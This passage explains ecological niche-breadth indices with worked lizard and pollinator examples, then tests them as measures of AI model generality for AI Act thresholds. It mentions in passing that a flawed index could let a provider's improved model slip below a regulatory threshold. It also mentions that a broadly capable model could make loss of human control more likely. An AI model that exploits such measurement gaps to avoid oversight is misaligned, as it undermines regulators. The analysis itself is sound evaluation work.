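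The chapter's worked example is the diet of the whiptail lizard, which Eric Pianka recorded in the south-western United States using 19 categories of food. Termites make up 30.0 percent of the diet, insect larvae 18.1 percent, beetles 17.2 percent and grasshoppers 11.1 percent. The other 15 categories make up the remaining 23.6 percent. The squares of the 19 shares add up to 0.1716, so B is 1/0.1716, or 5.83, and the rescaled index is (5.83 − 1)/(19 − 1), or 0.27. The table also gives values for the side-blotched lizard, calculated in the same way from Pianka's figures.

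| Measure | Whiptail lizard | Side-blotched lizard |
|---|---|---|
| Foods eaten at all | 19 | 18 |
| Foods above 5% of the diet | 4 | 7 |
| Levins' B | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Levins' index, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shannon evenness | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The side-blotched lizard has the broader diet by four of the five measures. It has the narrower diet by the count of all foods eaten, because its diet contained no scorpions. Scorpions are only 1.3 percent of the whiptail's diet, and an ecologist might reasonably not want the ranking to depend on them. Counting only foods above a minimum share avoids that problem, but the result then depends on foods near the cutoff. Cockroaches, at 4.8 percent of the whiptail's diet, just miss the 5 percent minimum for a frequent food. With a minimum of 3 percent, the whiptail has seven frequent foods and the side-blotched lizard eight, so most of the difference between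 them disappears.

Another weakness of counting is that it treats every link above the minimum as equal. *Measuring specialization in species interaction networks* (Blüthgen, Menzel and Blüthgen, 2006) compared records of insects visiting flowers in British meadows and Argentinian forests. The records included a similar share of the possible pairs of insect and plant, 15 percent in Britain and 13 percent in Argentina. But the networks differed widely on a measure that accounts for how frequent the visits were. On its scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete specialisation, the British network scored 0.24 and the Argentinian one 0.63.

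Levins' index and Shannon evenness give the whiptail very different values, 0.27 and 0.71, although both run from 0 to 1 and use the same shares. With a dividing line of 0.5, the lizard would be a specialist by Levins' index and a generalist by Shannon's. They differ because Levins' index squares each share, which makes small shares tiny. The whiptail's four main foods make up 76 percent of its diet but 96 percent of Σp², so the other 15 hardly affect Levins' index. In Shannon's formula, those 15 foods contribute about 42 percent of the total. Levins' index mostly describes how a species divides its use among its main foods, while Shannon's also reflects the variety of its minor ones. *Dietary niche partitioning of three Sky Island Sceloporus lizards* uses both indices for this reason.

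Newer work often expresses the measures as effective numbers, meaning the number of equally used categories that would give the same result. *Refining Niche Metric Calculations* (Özkan, Özdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes these as intuitive and mathematically coherent. For the whiptail, the effective number of foods is 19 if every food counts equally, 8.2 by Shannon's formula (e raised to the power H′) and 5.8 by Levins' formula. The three figures differ only in how heavily they discount the foods that the lizard seldom eats.

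### Allowing for what is available

Levins' and Shannon's formulas leave out how much of each resource there is. Colwell and Futuyma take the highest possible score to mean that a species doesn't discriminate between resource states, which is true only if the states are equally common. Where 80 percent of the insects are ants, a lizard that eats whatever insects it meets will eat mostly ants, and both formulas will make it look specialised.

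Three indices correct for this by comparing p with a, the share of all available resources that each state makes up. Stuart Hurlbert's, from 1978, extends Levins' formula:

B′ = 1 / Σ(p²/a)

Hurlbert's index of niche breadth has a maximum of 1, which a species reaches when it uses every resource in proportion to its availability. The minimum is the availability of the rarest resource, which a species reaches when it uses only that resource. When all resources are equally available, rescaling the index to run from 0 to 1 gives the same value as the rescaled Levins index.

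Feinsinger, Spears and Poole proposed proportional similarity in 1981:

PS = Σ min(p, a)

To calculate PS, ecologists take the smaller of the two shares for each resource and add up these smaller values. If the two sets of shares are drawn as bar charts and overlaid, PS is the area the charts have in common.

Smith's measure, from 1982, multiplies the shares and takes the square root:

FT = Σ√(pa)

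If all 19 foods are equally available to the whiptail, FT is 0.78 and PS is 0.45. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* describes FT as running from 0 to 1, but FT never quite reaches 0. A lizard that ate only one of 19 equally common foods would score √(1/19), or 0.23, so a score of 0.78 indicates a less general diet than it would on a scale that started at 0.

The indices diverge further when availability is unequal. Suppose that the insects in a lizard's surroundings are 80 percent ants, 15 percent beetles and 5 percent termites, and that its diet is 60 percent ants, 10 percent beetles and 30 percent termites. Hurlbert's sum is

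0.6²/0.80 + 0.1²/0.15 + 0.3²/0.05 = 0.45 + 0.07 + 1.80 = 2.32

so B′ is 1/2.32, or 0.43. Proportional similarity is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.75. Smith's measure is √0.48 + √0.015 + √0.015 = 0.94. The table compares this invented lizard with four others in the same surroundings.

| Diet | Levins, rescaled | Hurlbert | Smith | Proportional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% ants, 10% beetles, 30% termites | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
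| Same as availability | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal thirds | 1 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Ants only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Termites only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Levins' index measures how evenly an animal uses different resources, while the other three indices measure how closely its use matches what is available. The lizard that eats equal thirds is a perfect generalist by Levins' index but fairly specialised by Hurlbert's, because it must seek out termites to eat that way. The lizard that eats only ants has the narrowest possible diet by Levins' index but scores at least 0.80 on the other three. A low score on those three suggests that an animal is selective, not necessarily that it eats few foods.

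### Why the corrected indices disagree

Rewriting the formulas in terms of the gap between use and availability shows where the disagreement comes from:

Σ(p²/a) = 1 + Σ(p − a)²/a

PS = 1 − ½ Σ|p − a|

FT = 1 − ½ Σ(√p − √a)²

For the lizard in the first row of the table, ants' share of the diet is 20 percentage points below their share of the available prey, beetles' is 5 points below, and termites' is 25 points above. Hurlbert's formula squares each gap and divides it by the prey's availability. Termite availability is 0.05, so the division multiplies the squared termite gap by 20, and termites account for 95 percent of the lizard's departure from perfect generality. Proportional similarity adds the sizes of the gaps without squaring or dividing them, so termites account for half. In Smith's formula, termites account for 84 percent of the departure, but the square roots shrink all the gaps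 so much that the final score stays close to 1.

Proportional similarity responds mainly to common resources because only they have many percentage points to lose. If a diet matched availability, halving its share of ants would create a gap of 40 points, while tripling its share of termites would create a gap of only 10. Hurlbert's index reacts strongly to rare resources, but only when an animal uses them more than their availability would predict. A lizard that ate 85 percent ants, 15 percent beetles and no termites would still score 0.95 on the index.

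Different measures of niche breadth can rank the same animals differently. Suppose the available prey is 80 percent ants, 15 percent beetles and 5 percent termites. One lizard eats 80 percent ants and 20 percent termites, and another eats 60 percent ants, 30 percent beetles and 10 percent termites. The first has the broader niche by proportional similarity (0.85 versus 0.80), but the second has the broader niche by Hurlbert's index (0.80 versus 0.63).

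The indices also disagree on real data. Blüthgen and colleagues calculated Hurlbert's and Smith's indices for the 90 pollinators in the Argentinian network, along with their own index, d′, which rises with specialisation. The rank correlation with d′ was −0.49 for Hurlbert's index and −0.36 for Smith's. At that strength, many species will change rank when the researcher changes the index, although Blüthgen and colleagues call the indices "reasonably well correlated".

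### The dispute over which index is best

Hurlbert rejected the Shannon index because it has no simple ecological interpretation, and preferred Levins' formula with a correction for resource availability. *A gentle depilation of the niche* (Hurlbert, 1981) argues that ecologists should measure resource use as the chance that an animal uses a given unit of a resource, instead of as a share of the animal's total use. This requires data on how much of each resource exists, but it also shows how much remains for other species, which matters in studies of competition.

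In 1979, Peter Petraitis compared how probable an observed diet would be if the animal took food at random with how probable it is given the proportions in which the animal eats each food. His measure, exp(−Σ p ln(p/a)), is 1 for an animal that eats foods exactly in proportion to their availability and 0.72 for the lizard in the first row of the table. The same quantity can be used in a standard significance test, so an ecologist can check whether an animal is selective before asking how selective it is.

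Feinsinger and colleagues wanted a simple measure that could separate a species' preferences from the abundance of resources. As Devictor and colleagues explain, an index that ignores availability cannot distinguish a species with strong preferences from one that takes resources as they occur. Smith accepted Feinsinger's aim but objected that proportional similarity gives too little weight to rare resources and Hurlbert's index gives them too much. Smith also pointed out that FT has a known sampling distribution, which makes confidence intervals easy to calculate.

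Each argument is sound for some purpose. If a species depends on a rare plant, a conservationist needs an index that registers the dependence, as Hurlbert's does. But if rare resources are poorly surveyed, this sensitivity is a fault, because a small error in a tiny value of *a* can change the result a great deal. *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* concludes that the choice depends entirely on whether the ecologist wants to emphasise dominant or rare resources.

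Blüthgen and colleagues found a fault in both Hurlbert's and Smith's indices. They imagined an insect that visits only one plant, which no other insect visits, and measured each plant's availability by its share of all visits. With a single visit, the insect scored 0 on Hurlbert's rescaled index and 0.14 on Smith's. With 50 visits, its scores rose to 0.31 and 0.70 because its own visits made the plant look common, although 50 exclusive visits are much stronger evidence of specialisation than one. Their index d′ compares Σ p ln(p/a), the quantity in Petraitis's exponent, with the highest value possible for that insect, so it stays at 1 however many visits the insect makes. The fault arises partly from using visits to estimate availability, since an independent count of flowers would not have risen with them. But they argue that visits often reflect availability better than a count does, because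 some flowers produce far more nectar than others.

More recent work has largely stopped looking for a single best metric. Devictor and colleagues consider the search for a unique metric of specialisation "probably meaningless" and recommend publicising the strengths and weaknesses of each so that researchers can match the measure to the question. Software such as *MicroNiche*, a package for microbial data (Finn, 2020), makes comparison easy by offering Levins', Hurlbert's and Feinsinger's indices together.

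The choice of measure often depends on the available data. *Habitat Selectivity and Reliance on Live Corals for Indo-Pacific Hawkfishes* recorded where each fish perched using the same categories as its surveys of the seabed, so it could use Smith's measure. *Leaf Trait Divergence and Elevational Adaptation in Endangered Fagus hayatae*, a study of a rare beech, used Levins' and Shannon's indices because the availability of resources in its plots was uncertain. According to Özkan and colleagues, those two indices are still the most widely used. This may be more because availability is hard to measure than because ecologists have concluded that these indices are better.

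Studies that use the same index may not report comparable numbers. *Ecological drivers of the colon cancer microbiome* (2026) divides Levins' B by the number of resource states, which is two in that study (healthy tissue and tumour). On this scale, a bacterium that lives only in tumours scores 0.5. On the usual rescaled version, it would score 0, and 0.5 would mean a moderately broad niche.

There is also no standard cutoff between specialists and generalists. *Growth-Associated Ecological Reorganization of the Gut Microbiota in Larimichthys crocea* (2026) studied bacteria in 15 gut samples from a farmed fish species. It used the default settings of an analysis platform, which classed bacteria with a B below 1.5 as specialists and those above 2.0 as generalists. B could be as high as 15, but a bacterium spread equally over just three samples would count as a generalist. According to the paper,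 these categories are statistical and do not directly measure the range of conditions a bacterium can tolerate.

### What a species could use and what it does use

Every index calculated from field records measures only a species' realised niche, which is the set of resources it actually uses. Its fundamental niche is the wider set it could use, which Hurlbert defines as what it would use if its competitors were gone. Lizards may have a broader niche in Australian deserts than in the Kalahari because fewer birds, mammals and snakes compete with them there. A lizard with a narrow diet in the Kalahari might be able to eat other foods but lose them to its competitors.

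Removing a predator or improving the climate can widen a niche, just as removing a competitor can, so Hurlbert proposed the broader term "unconstrained niche" for what a species uses after any particular constraint is relaxed. The fundamental niche is therefore less fixed than its name suggests, because it depends on which constraint the ecologist removes. Removing a competitor also affects other species, which may in turn change the resources available.

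The realised niche is usually smaller than the fundamental niche, but it can be larger. *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies*, a study of microbes, gives metabolic dependence as a reason. A bacterium that cannot make a nutrient may still live where its neighbours supply it. Animals can also be found in habitats that cannot sustain them, if enough newcomers keep arriving from better habitats nearby. They can also be absent from suitable habitats they cannot reach.

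So field records alone can't reveal a fundamental niche. The lizard that eats only ants might be unable to digest anything else, or it might eat beetles readily if ants became scarce. Its row in the resource matrix and its score on every index would be the same either way.

Experiments can remove some of the constraints. Granot and colleagues tested sea squirts, animals that settle on hard surfaces, by hanging plates in the Red Sea and the Mediterranean. Each plate had equal areas of six habitats, made by combining three materials with two levels of light and current, so Levins' index needed no correction for availability. In the Red Sea, species that had already colonised the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal scored about 0.24 higher on the rescaled index than species that had not. In the Mediterranean, the difference between introduced and native species was similar but could have been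 due to chance, because only ten native animals settled on the plates. The experiment still measured a realised niche, because the species settled on the plates together and could compete.

Devictor and colleagues recommend measuring a fundamental niche with controlled experiments that test a species on each resource separately and record its growth, survival or reproduction. For a given average performance, a species is more specialized if its results vary more from one resource to the next. They note that researchers often skip such experiments and assign scores from what they already know about a species. In a row of the resource matrix, the shares of a diet must add up to 1, so a lizard that eats proportionally more termites must eat proportionally less of something else. Growth rates have no fixed total, so a species can do well on every food it is given, or badly on all of them.

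## What niche breadth indices measure when applied to AI test scores

To apply a niche breadth index to an AI system, an examiner has to replace p, the share of a species' resource use that goes to each resource state. The tasks in the test battery can stand in for resource states, but a model has no direct equivalent of resource use. The examiner could enter the share of users' requests that each task attracts, the share of the model's total test score that each task contributes, or a 1 for each task the model passes and a 0 for each it fails. The formula stays the same, but it measures something different in each case. Using these indices to evaluate AI is an extrapolation from ecology, not an established method, so the case for each version depends on how the arithmetic behaves.

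### Shares of actual use

Request shares are the closest match to what ecologists record in the field, because they describe a realised niche, the tasks that people actually bring to a model. The latest published figures are in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers personal ChatGPT accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. A language model sorts a sample of a million messages a month into seven topics. The table gives the shares that Rijo (2026) took from these files for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, with the last three topics combined.

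| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Seeking information, self-expression, other | 24.3% | 37.1% |

Levins' B, which has a maximum of 7 here, was between 3.8 and 4.5 in 2024 and between 4.5 and 5.5 in 2026, however the last row is split among its three topics. Practical guidance is the largest single topic in 2026, which limits how uneven the split can be. Use at work has also become less concentrated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work requests into 165 activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ten most common activities fell from 56.0 percent of these requests in early 2025 to 51.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, averaged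 over 74 countries.

By this measure, ChatGPT has become more of a generalist. But the share of programming and maths fell by two thirds over the same period, which doesn't suggest that the models got worse at them. The data exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Codex is no longer counted.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has seen a similar shift in coding from its chat app to its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of conversations in the app but 33 percent of API traffic. The same models therefore have a broader niche in the app than in the API. The app's figure had been 24 percent three months earlier, and part of the change came from a fall in coursework while some students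 were on winter break. Other uses also vary with the calendar. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

Competition from other models can narrow a model's niche, just as competition from other species can narrow a lizard's. Paying users of Claude can choose between a more capable model, Opus, and cheaper ones. According to Anthropic, they used Opus for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks but 45 percent of educational ones. The cheaper models may tutor well enough, and heavy use of Opus counts against a user's limits, so the lower share for education doesn't mean Opus is a poor tutor.

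Breadth of use also depends on the users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of task categories they had tried, out of 53. The count is cumulative, so it could only rise, but it shows that people's early use understates the range of tasks they later find. Experience also seems to affect results. In Anthropic's data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. However, Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

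An ecologist would correct for availability, which here means how much of each kind of work people need done. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations in Anthropic's app, while such occupations account for 4 percent of US employment. Claude would therefore score as selective on an index such as Hurlbert's. That score would reflect who uses Claude, since programmers make up a far larger share of its users than of the workforce.

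The choice of categories affects the result as much as it does in ecology. In OpenAI's data, the largest topic accounts for 28 percent of messages. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 American adults, uses 28 subjects, and the largest, health, accounts for about one conversation in ten. OpenAI has also revised its own series, in which its economists had put requests unrelated to work at 53 percent in June 2024 and above 70 percent a year later. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the new series starts at 48.4 percent in July 2024 and had reached only 67.8 percent by September 2026. To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to the figures and withholds any cell with 100 or fewer requests. Withholding these cells removes the rare uses, which have the most effect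 on a plain count of uses.

Even perfect usage data would show only what people ask a model to do, not whether it succeeds. Animals sometimes turn up in habitats that can't sustain them, and people likewise bring models tasks that the models do badly. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, therefore measures how often each work activity occurs and, separately, how often it succeeds. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

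An AI system may be able to do tasks that people don't ask it to do. Anthropic compares the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude ("observed exposure") with the share that a language model could do in theory ("theoretical exposure"). These resemble the realised niche and the fundamental niche, respectively. When Anthropic asked users how much of their own work AI could do unaided, their answers were systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Those users were more enthusiastic about AI than most people, so their answers may be too high for workers in general.

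Usage data can still help a regulator. If thousands of people keep returning to a model for legal, medical and programming work, it is probably of some use in all three, and it clearly fits into many products. The data can also reveal uses that no test covers. But a new model has no users when it reaches the market, which is when the AI Act's duties begin. Once it has users, the provider holds the records, and public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses often address the companies' own questions.

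### Shares of the total score

Test scores avoid most of these problems, because the examiner chooses the tasks and gives all of them to every model. The obvious way to turn the scores into shares is to divide each one by the total. If a model scores x on each task, on a scale from 0 to 1, then p = x / Σx, and Levins' index becomes

B = 1 / Σp² = (Σx)² / Σx²

This index ignores how good the model is. Multiply every score by the same number c. The top of the fraction grows by c² and so does the bottom, so B stays the same. A model that gets half as many answers right on every task is exactly as broad as before. And if all n scores are equal, the formula gives

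B = (nx)² / (nx²) = n

which is the maximum, whatever x is. A system that scores 0.05 on each of ten tasks therefore gets a rescaled Levins value of 1, the mark of a perfect generalist.

A second system scores 0.95 on eight of the tasks and 0.30 on the other two. Its scores add up to 8.2 and their squares to 7.40, so B is 8.2²/7.40, or 9.09. The rescaled value is (9.09 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.90. The second system scores six times as high as the first on its two worst tasks and nineteen times as high on the rest, yet its breadth is lower.

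Shannon's, Hurlbert's and Smith's formulas and proportional similarity have the same problem, because they all depend on the scores only through the proportions p. When the tasks are weighted equally, each index gives the first system the highest possible value. Shannon evenness gives the second system 0.97.

Multiple-choice tests easily trigger the fault. A program that guesses at random on ten tests with four options per question scores about 25% on each, so its breadth is close to 1. In the invented scores used earlier to illustrate the AI Act's definition, the small language model passed only one task in five, yet its rescaled Levins value is 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the large language model.

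The index is also bad at separating strong models. If a model earns at least half marks on all ten tasks, its rescaled value can't fall below 0.88, which is what it gets with full marks on three tasks and half marks on seven. Strong models with quite different profiles will therefore land in the top eighth of the scale, alongside weak models with similarly low scores on every task.

The resource matrix leaves out how much an animal eats in total. This is a problem less often in ecology than in AI testing, because an animal must eat enough to survive. A lizard that was equally bad at catching all 19 kinds of prey would starve, so ecologists would not record it as a broad feeder. An AI model that fails every test still gets a row of scores, and the index can rate it as broad if those scores are equally low.

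Shares also mean something different for diets and test scores. An animal has limited time and can hold only so much food, so eating more of one food leaves less room for others. A model can improve at algebra without getting worse at translation, but dividing each score by the total still makes translation's share fall. Test scores are closer to the growth rates that ecologists measure in the laboratory, which also have no fixed total.

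### A pass or a fail on each task

In the third version, the examiner enters 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This version comes closest to measuring a fundamental niche, since it resembles the experiments in which ecologists offer a species each resource separately to see whether it can live on it. The result is still an estimate, because a model may fail a task only because the examiner worded the instructions badly or withheld a tool, just as a lizard in a laboratory may refuse food it could live on.

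With ones and zeros, Levins' formula becomes very simple. If the model passes k tasks, the scores add up to k and so do their squares, so

B = k² / k = k

B now equals k, the number of tasks passed, and dividing it by n gives task coverage when all tasks have equal weight. Shannon's formula also gives k as the effective number of tasks. The two formulas gave different results for the whiptail lizard because they discount rarely eaten foods to different degrees. They give the same result here because each passed task has an equal share, so neither formula discounts any of them.

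Coverage also emerges if the tasks have unequal weights. Let w be the weight of a task, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let W be the total weight of the tasks that the model passes. Hurlbert's index compares use with availability, so put w in the place of availability and give each passed task the share w/W. Then

B′ = 1 / Σ(p²/w) = 1 / Σ(w/W²) = 1 / (1/W) = W

where the sums run over the passed tasks. Hurlbert's index is therefore equal to task coverage by weight. Proportional similarity gives W too, as does Petraitis's measure, and Smith's gives the square root of W. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about which of these indices treats rare resources properly, and on pass-or-fail data the argument mostly disappears, because all of them put models in the same order. What remains is the choice of tasks, weights and pass mark.

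### Comparing the repairs

An examiner could account for the level of performance by requiring a passing score first, as the pass-or-fail version does, by multiplying breadth by the average score, or by reporting the average next to the unchanged index. The table shows the results of all three methods for four invented systems, with ten equally weighted tasks and a pass mark of 0.60.

| System | Scores | Average | Levins, rescaled | Average × Levins | Task coverage |
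|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savant | 0.99 on one task, 0.05 on nine | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Weak generalist | 0.30 on all ten | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Half-specialist | 1 on five tasks, 0 on five | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 50% |
| Strong all-rounder | 0.95 on eight tasks, 0.30 on two | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 80% |

Multiplying a system's average score by its evenness ranks the weak generalist, which passes nothing, above the half-specialist, which does half the tasks perfectly. It still puts the strong all-rounder first and the savant last, which looks right. A narrow system's failures count against it twice, because they lower both its average and its evenness. If it is perfect at some tasks and scores 0 on the rest, its combined score is roughly the square of the fraction it can do.

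The product can also fall when a model improves. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on nine tasks and 0.9 on the tenth. If its provider raises the tenth score to 1, the product drops from 0.512 to 0.508. The drop is small, but improving a model shouldn't help its provider stay below a threshold that triggers legal duties.

In the same January report, Anthropic also estimates how much of each occupation Claude can do. It weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. Multiplying task by task avoids the double penalty, and a better score always raises the result. But the result is close to a weighted average, so succeeding half the time on every task counts the same as succeeding every time on half of them.

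Reporting both numbers makes all four systems easy to tell apart, but turning the pair into a rule is difficult. Suppose a duty applies to models with an average of at least 0.5 and a rescaled Levins value of at least 0.9. A model that scores 0.5 on all ten tasks is covered. If its developer then raises three of the scores to 1, the average rises to 0.65 but the Levins value falls to 0.88, so the duty no longer applies, even though the model has improved on three tasks and worsened on none.

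Task coverage doesn't have this fault. A better score can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, so coverage can't fall when a model improves. Coverage also ranks the systems sensibly, with the weak generalist last because it does nothing competently. And it follows the wording of the AI Act, which requires a wide range of tasks to be performed competently and doesn't mention evenness.

Coverage discards information about how far each score is from the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.60, it treats a score of 0.59 the same as 0.05, and 0.60 the same as 0.99, so a small change in the pass mark can greatly change a model's coverage. Publishing the whole capability profile with the coverage figure would show how many scores were close to the pass mark. Coverage is still the best of the three repairs for deciding which models are general, and the ecological formulas add little to it beyond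 a reason for preferring it.

### The jaggedness index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that works much like an inverted evenness index. "Jaggedness" is a common name for the way AI models do expert work in some areas and fail at things most people find easy. The authors work at Google DeepMind, but the paper isn't an official company statement.

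Morris and colleagues begin with the choice of categories and offer three frameworks. The first, cognitive abilities such as reasoning and memory, comes from research on human psychology and has only about ten to twenty categories. It may miss skills that people don't have, and nobody has shown that a model's score for "memory" predicts its performance on real work. The second, practical skills such as writing or coding, is easier for users to understand and matches many existing tests, but there are too many skills. One European database lists about 14,000, and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. The third, deployed impacts, is based on what people use models for. Morris and colleagues think it could be especially valuable to policymakers, but they warn that it is unstable and always lags behind events.

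The next step is to compare the model with people. For each task i, the examiner takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert if the examiner prefers. The max and min cut off extreme values at a limit C, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't dominate the rest. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to something meaningful, such as the 99th percentile of human performance, which is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The list of these values is the model's jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index is their standard deviation:

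J = √( (1/N) Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the z′ values. J runs from 0, for a perfectly smooth profile, to C.

The paper's only results come from a worked example with two Gemini models and two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Maths, z′ | Visual puzzles, z′ | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
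| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is smoother because it improved more on the visual puzzles. Levins' index also increases, with its rescaled value on the raw scores rising from 0.77 to 0.97. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z′ values, so the example illustrates the method but provides little information about how general either model is. Morris and colleagues leave proper estimates to future research.

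The numbers also depend on which people the examiner compares the model with. The paper compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts in maths and with people in general on the visual puzzles. Ordinary adults would do so badly in the maths competition that the model would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would then be 2.0 instead of 1.5. The limit also means that once a model improves to more than C standard deviations above people on every task, all its z′ values are equal and J is 0, however much its abilities still differ.

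Like Levins' index on score shares, J ignores level. Morris and colleagues say so plainly: a system that is equally bad at everything has a J of 0. But the two respond differently to a change in level. Levins' B depends on the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it stays the same when every score doubles. J isn't divided by anything, so it stays the same when every z′ value rises by an equal amount. (Dividing by the mean wouldn't work, because the mean of the z′ values can be zero or negative.)

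The human baseline also makes J similar to Hurlbert's index, which compares an animal's diet with the available food. A model with the same uneven strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, so J measures how unusual a model's profile is by human standards. This matters to users who expect a model that is good at hard tasks to manage easy ones. Morris and colleagues suggest also comparing the measured profile with the one that users perceive. A gap between the two could mean that users struggle to write good prompts, or that the tests don't represent real tasks.

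Unlike Levins' index, J barely distinguishes the strong all-rounder from the savant, which is a weakness in a measure of generality. Suppose people average 0.60 on each of the ten tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The weak generalist then has a J of 0, the strong all-rounder 1.30 and the savant 1.41. The last two are close because a standard deviation treats one high score among nine low ones the same as one low score among nine high ones. The average z′ does separate them, at 1.1 for the all-rounder and −2.3 for the savant, so J is only informative alongside a measure of overall performance.

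Morris and colleagues intend the measure to be used alongside others, and they don't treat a high or a low value as safer. A model with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense could cause accidents or help someone misuse it. A smoother model may be better able to carry out a long plan that needs many skills, which would make a loss of human control more likely. For generality itself, they look to the "floor" of a model's abilities, the general level that its peaks rise above. If the floor is the lowest score in the profile, it is 0.30 for both the weak generalist and the strong all-rounder.

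## Choosing the tasks and weighting them

Whoever divides a model's work into tasks and decides how much each one weighs also decides much of its measured task coverage. Indices of niche breadth in ecology have the same weakness, because a species counts as specialised if it uses few categories, and the result depends on how those categories are drawn. Colwell and Futuyma repeat an old joke in which the koala is a generalist because it eats a range of eucalyptus leaves, and the opossum is a specialist in garbage. An ecologist could get that result from any index of niche breadth by listing every kind of eucalyptus leaf separately and recording everything the opossum found in a bin as "garbage".

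*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives a similar example for AI. Suppose a language model translates messages on a social media platform. One could describe its use as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of a text). The first description makes the model look very general, but it would make a basic encryption routine look even more general. The last makes the model look specialised.

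El-Mhamdi and colleagues, for the purposes of their own argument, treat a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. They suggest counting the functions in its programming interface, but acknowledge that some functions are broader than others. This is a serious problem for a legal test. A chatbot that developers reach through a single "continue this text" function would have one task, and its provider could raise the count to fifty by giving each kind of request its own function. A task list that doesn't depend on the product avoids this problem, but the examiner then has to decide which tasks to include.

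### Range, spacing and nonlinearity

Colwell and Futuyma describe three ways a list of categories can distort a measure of breadth. They imagine an ecologist measuring how wide a range of soil moisture each of five mite species tolerates. At each of four sites, the ecologist samples ten plots between a dry hillside and a stream bank. The same species live at every site and have the same tolerances, so their niche breadths should be the same at every site. The measured breadths differ because the plots lie in different places.

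Range is how much of the moisture gradient the plots cover. The plots at one site run from dry to wet, while those at another cover only the drier ground. Mites that prefer dry soil turn up in more of the ten plots at the second site, so they look more like generalists there. Colwell and Futuyma use this to question a published finding that niches are narrower where more species live. The correlation could be spurious, because a survey that covers less of the gradient finds fewer species and also makes each species' niche look broader.

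A battery of only text tasks covers a limited part of what AI systems now do. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept the notes and programs it had written, and was then scored on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

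Those two chores are enough to change a coverage figure. No model can have loaded the dishwasher more than five times out of ten, so at a pass mark of 60 percent every model fails at least two of the ten robot tasks. If a model passes all ten tasks in a text battery, adding the robot tasks with equal weight lowers its coverage from 100 percent to at most 90 percent. The text battery alone could also miss a real difference between models, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol might both pass all of it even though Astra succeeded with the robot about 1.5 times as often as Sol.

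The right range of tasks changes as AI improves. In earlier tests by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, language models mostly failed to control a robot's joints directly, and they could not control a humanoid without a controller trained in advance. Tasks that every model fails lower all the coverage figures by the same proportion, so they don't help distinguish broad models from narrow ones, but leaving them out becomes a mistake once some models start to pass.

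Spacing is how the plots are distributed within the range. Two of the imaginary sites cover the whole gradient, but one has most of its plots at the two ends and the other has most in the middle. At each site, the mites that live where the plots are crowded look broadest.

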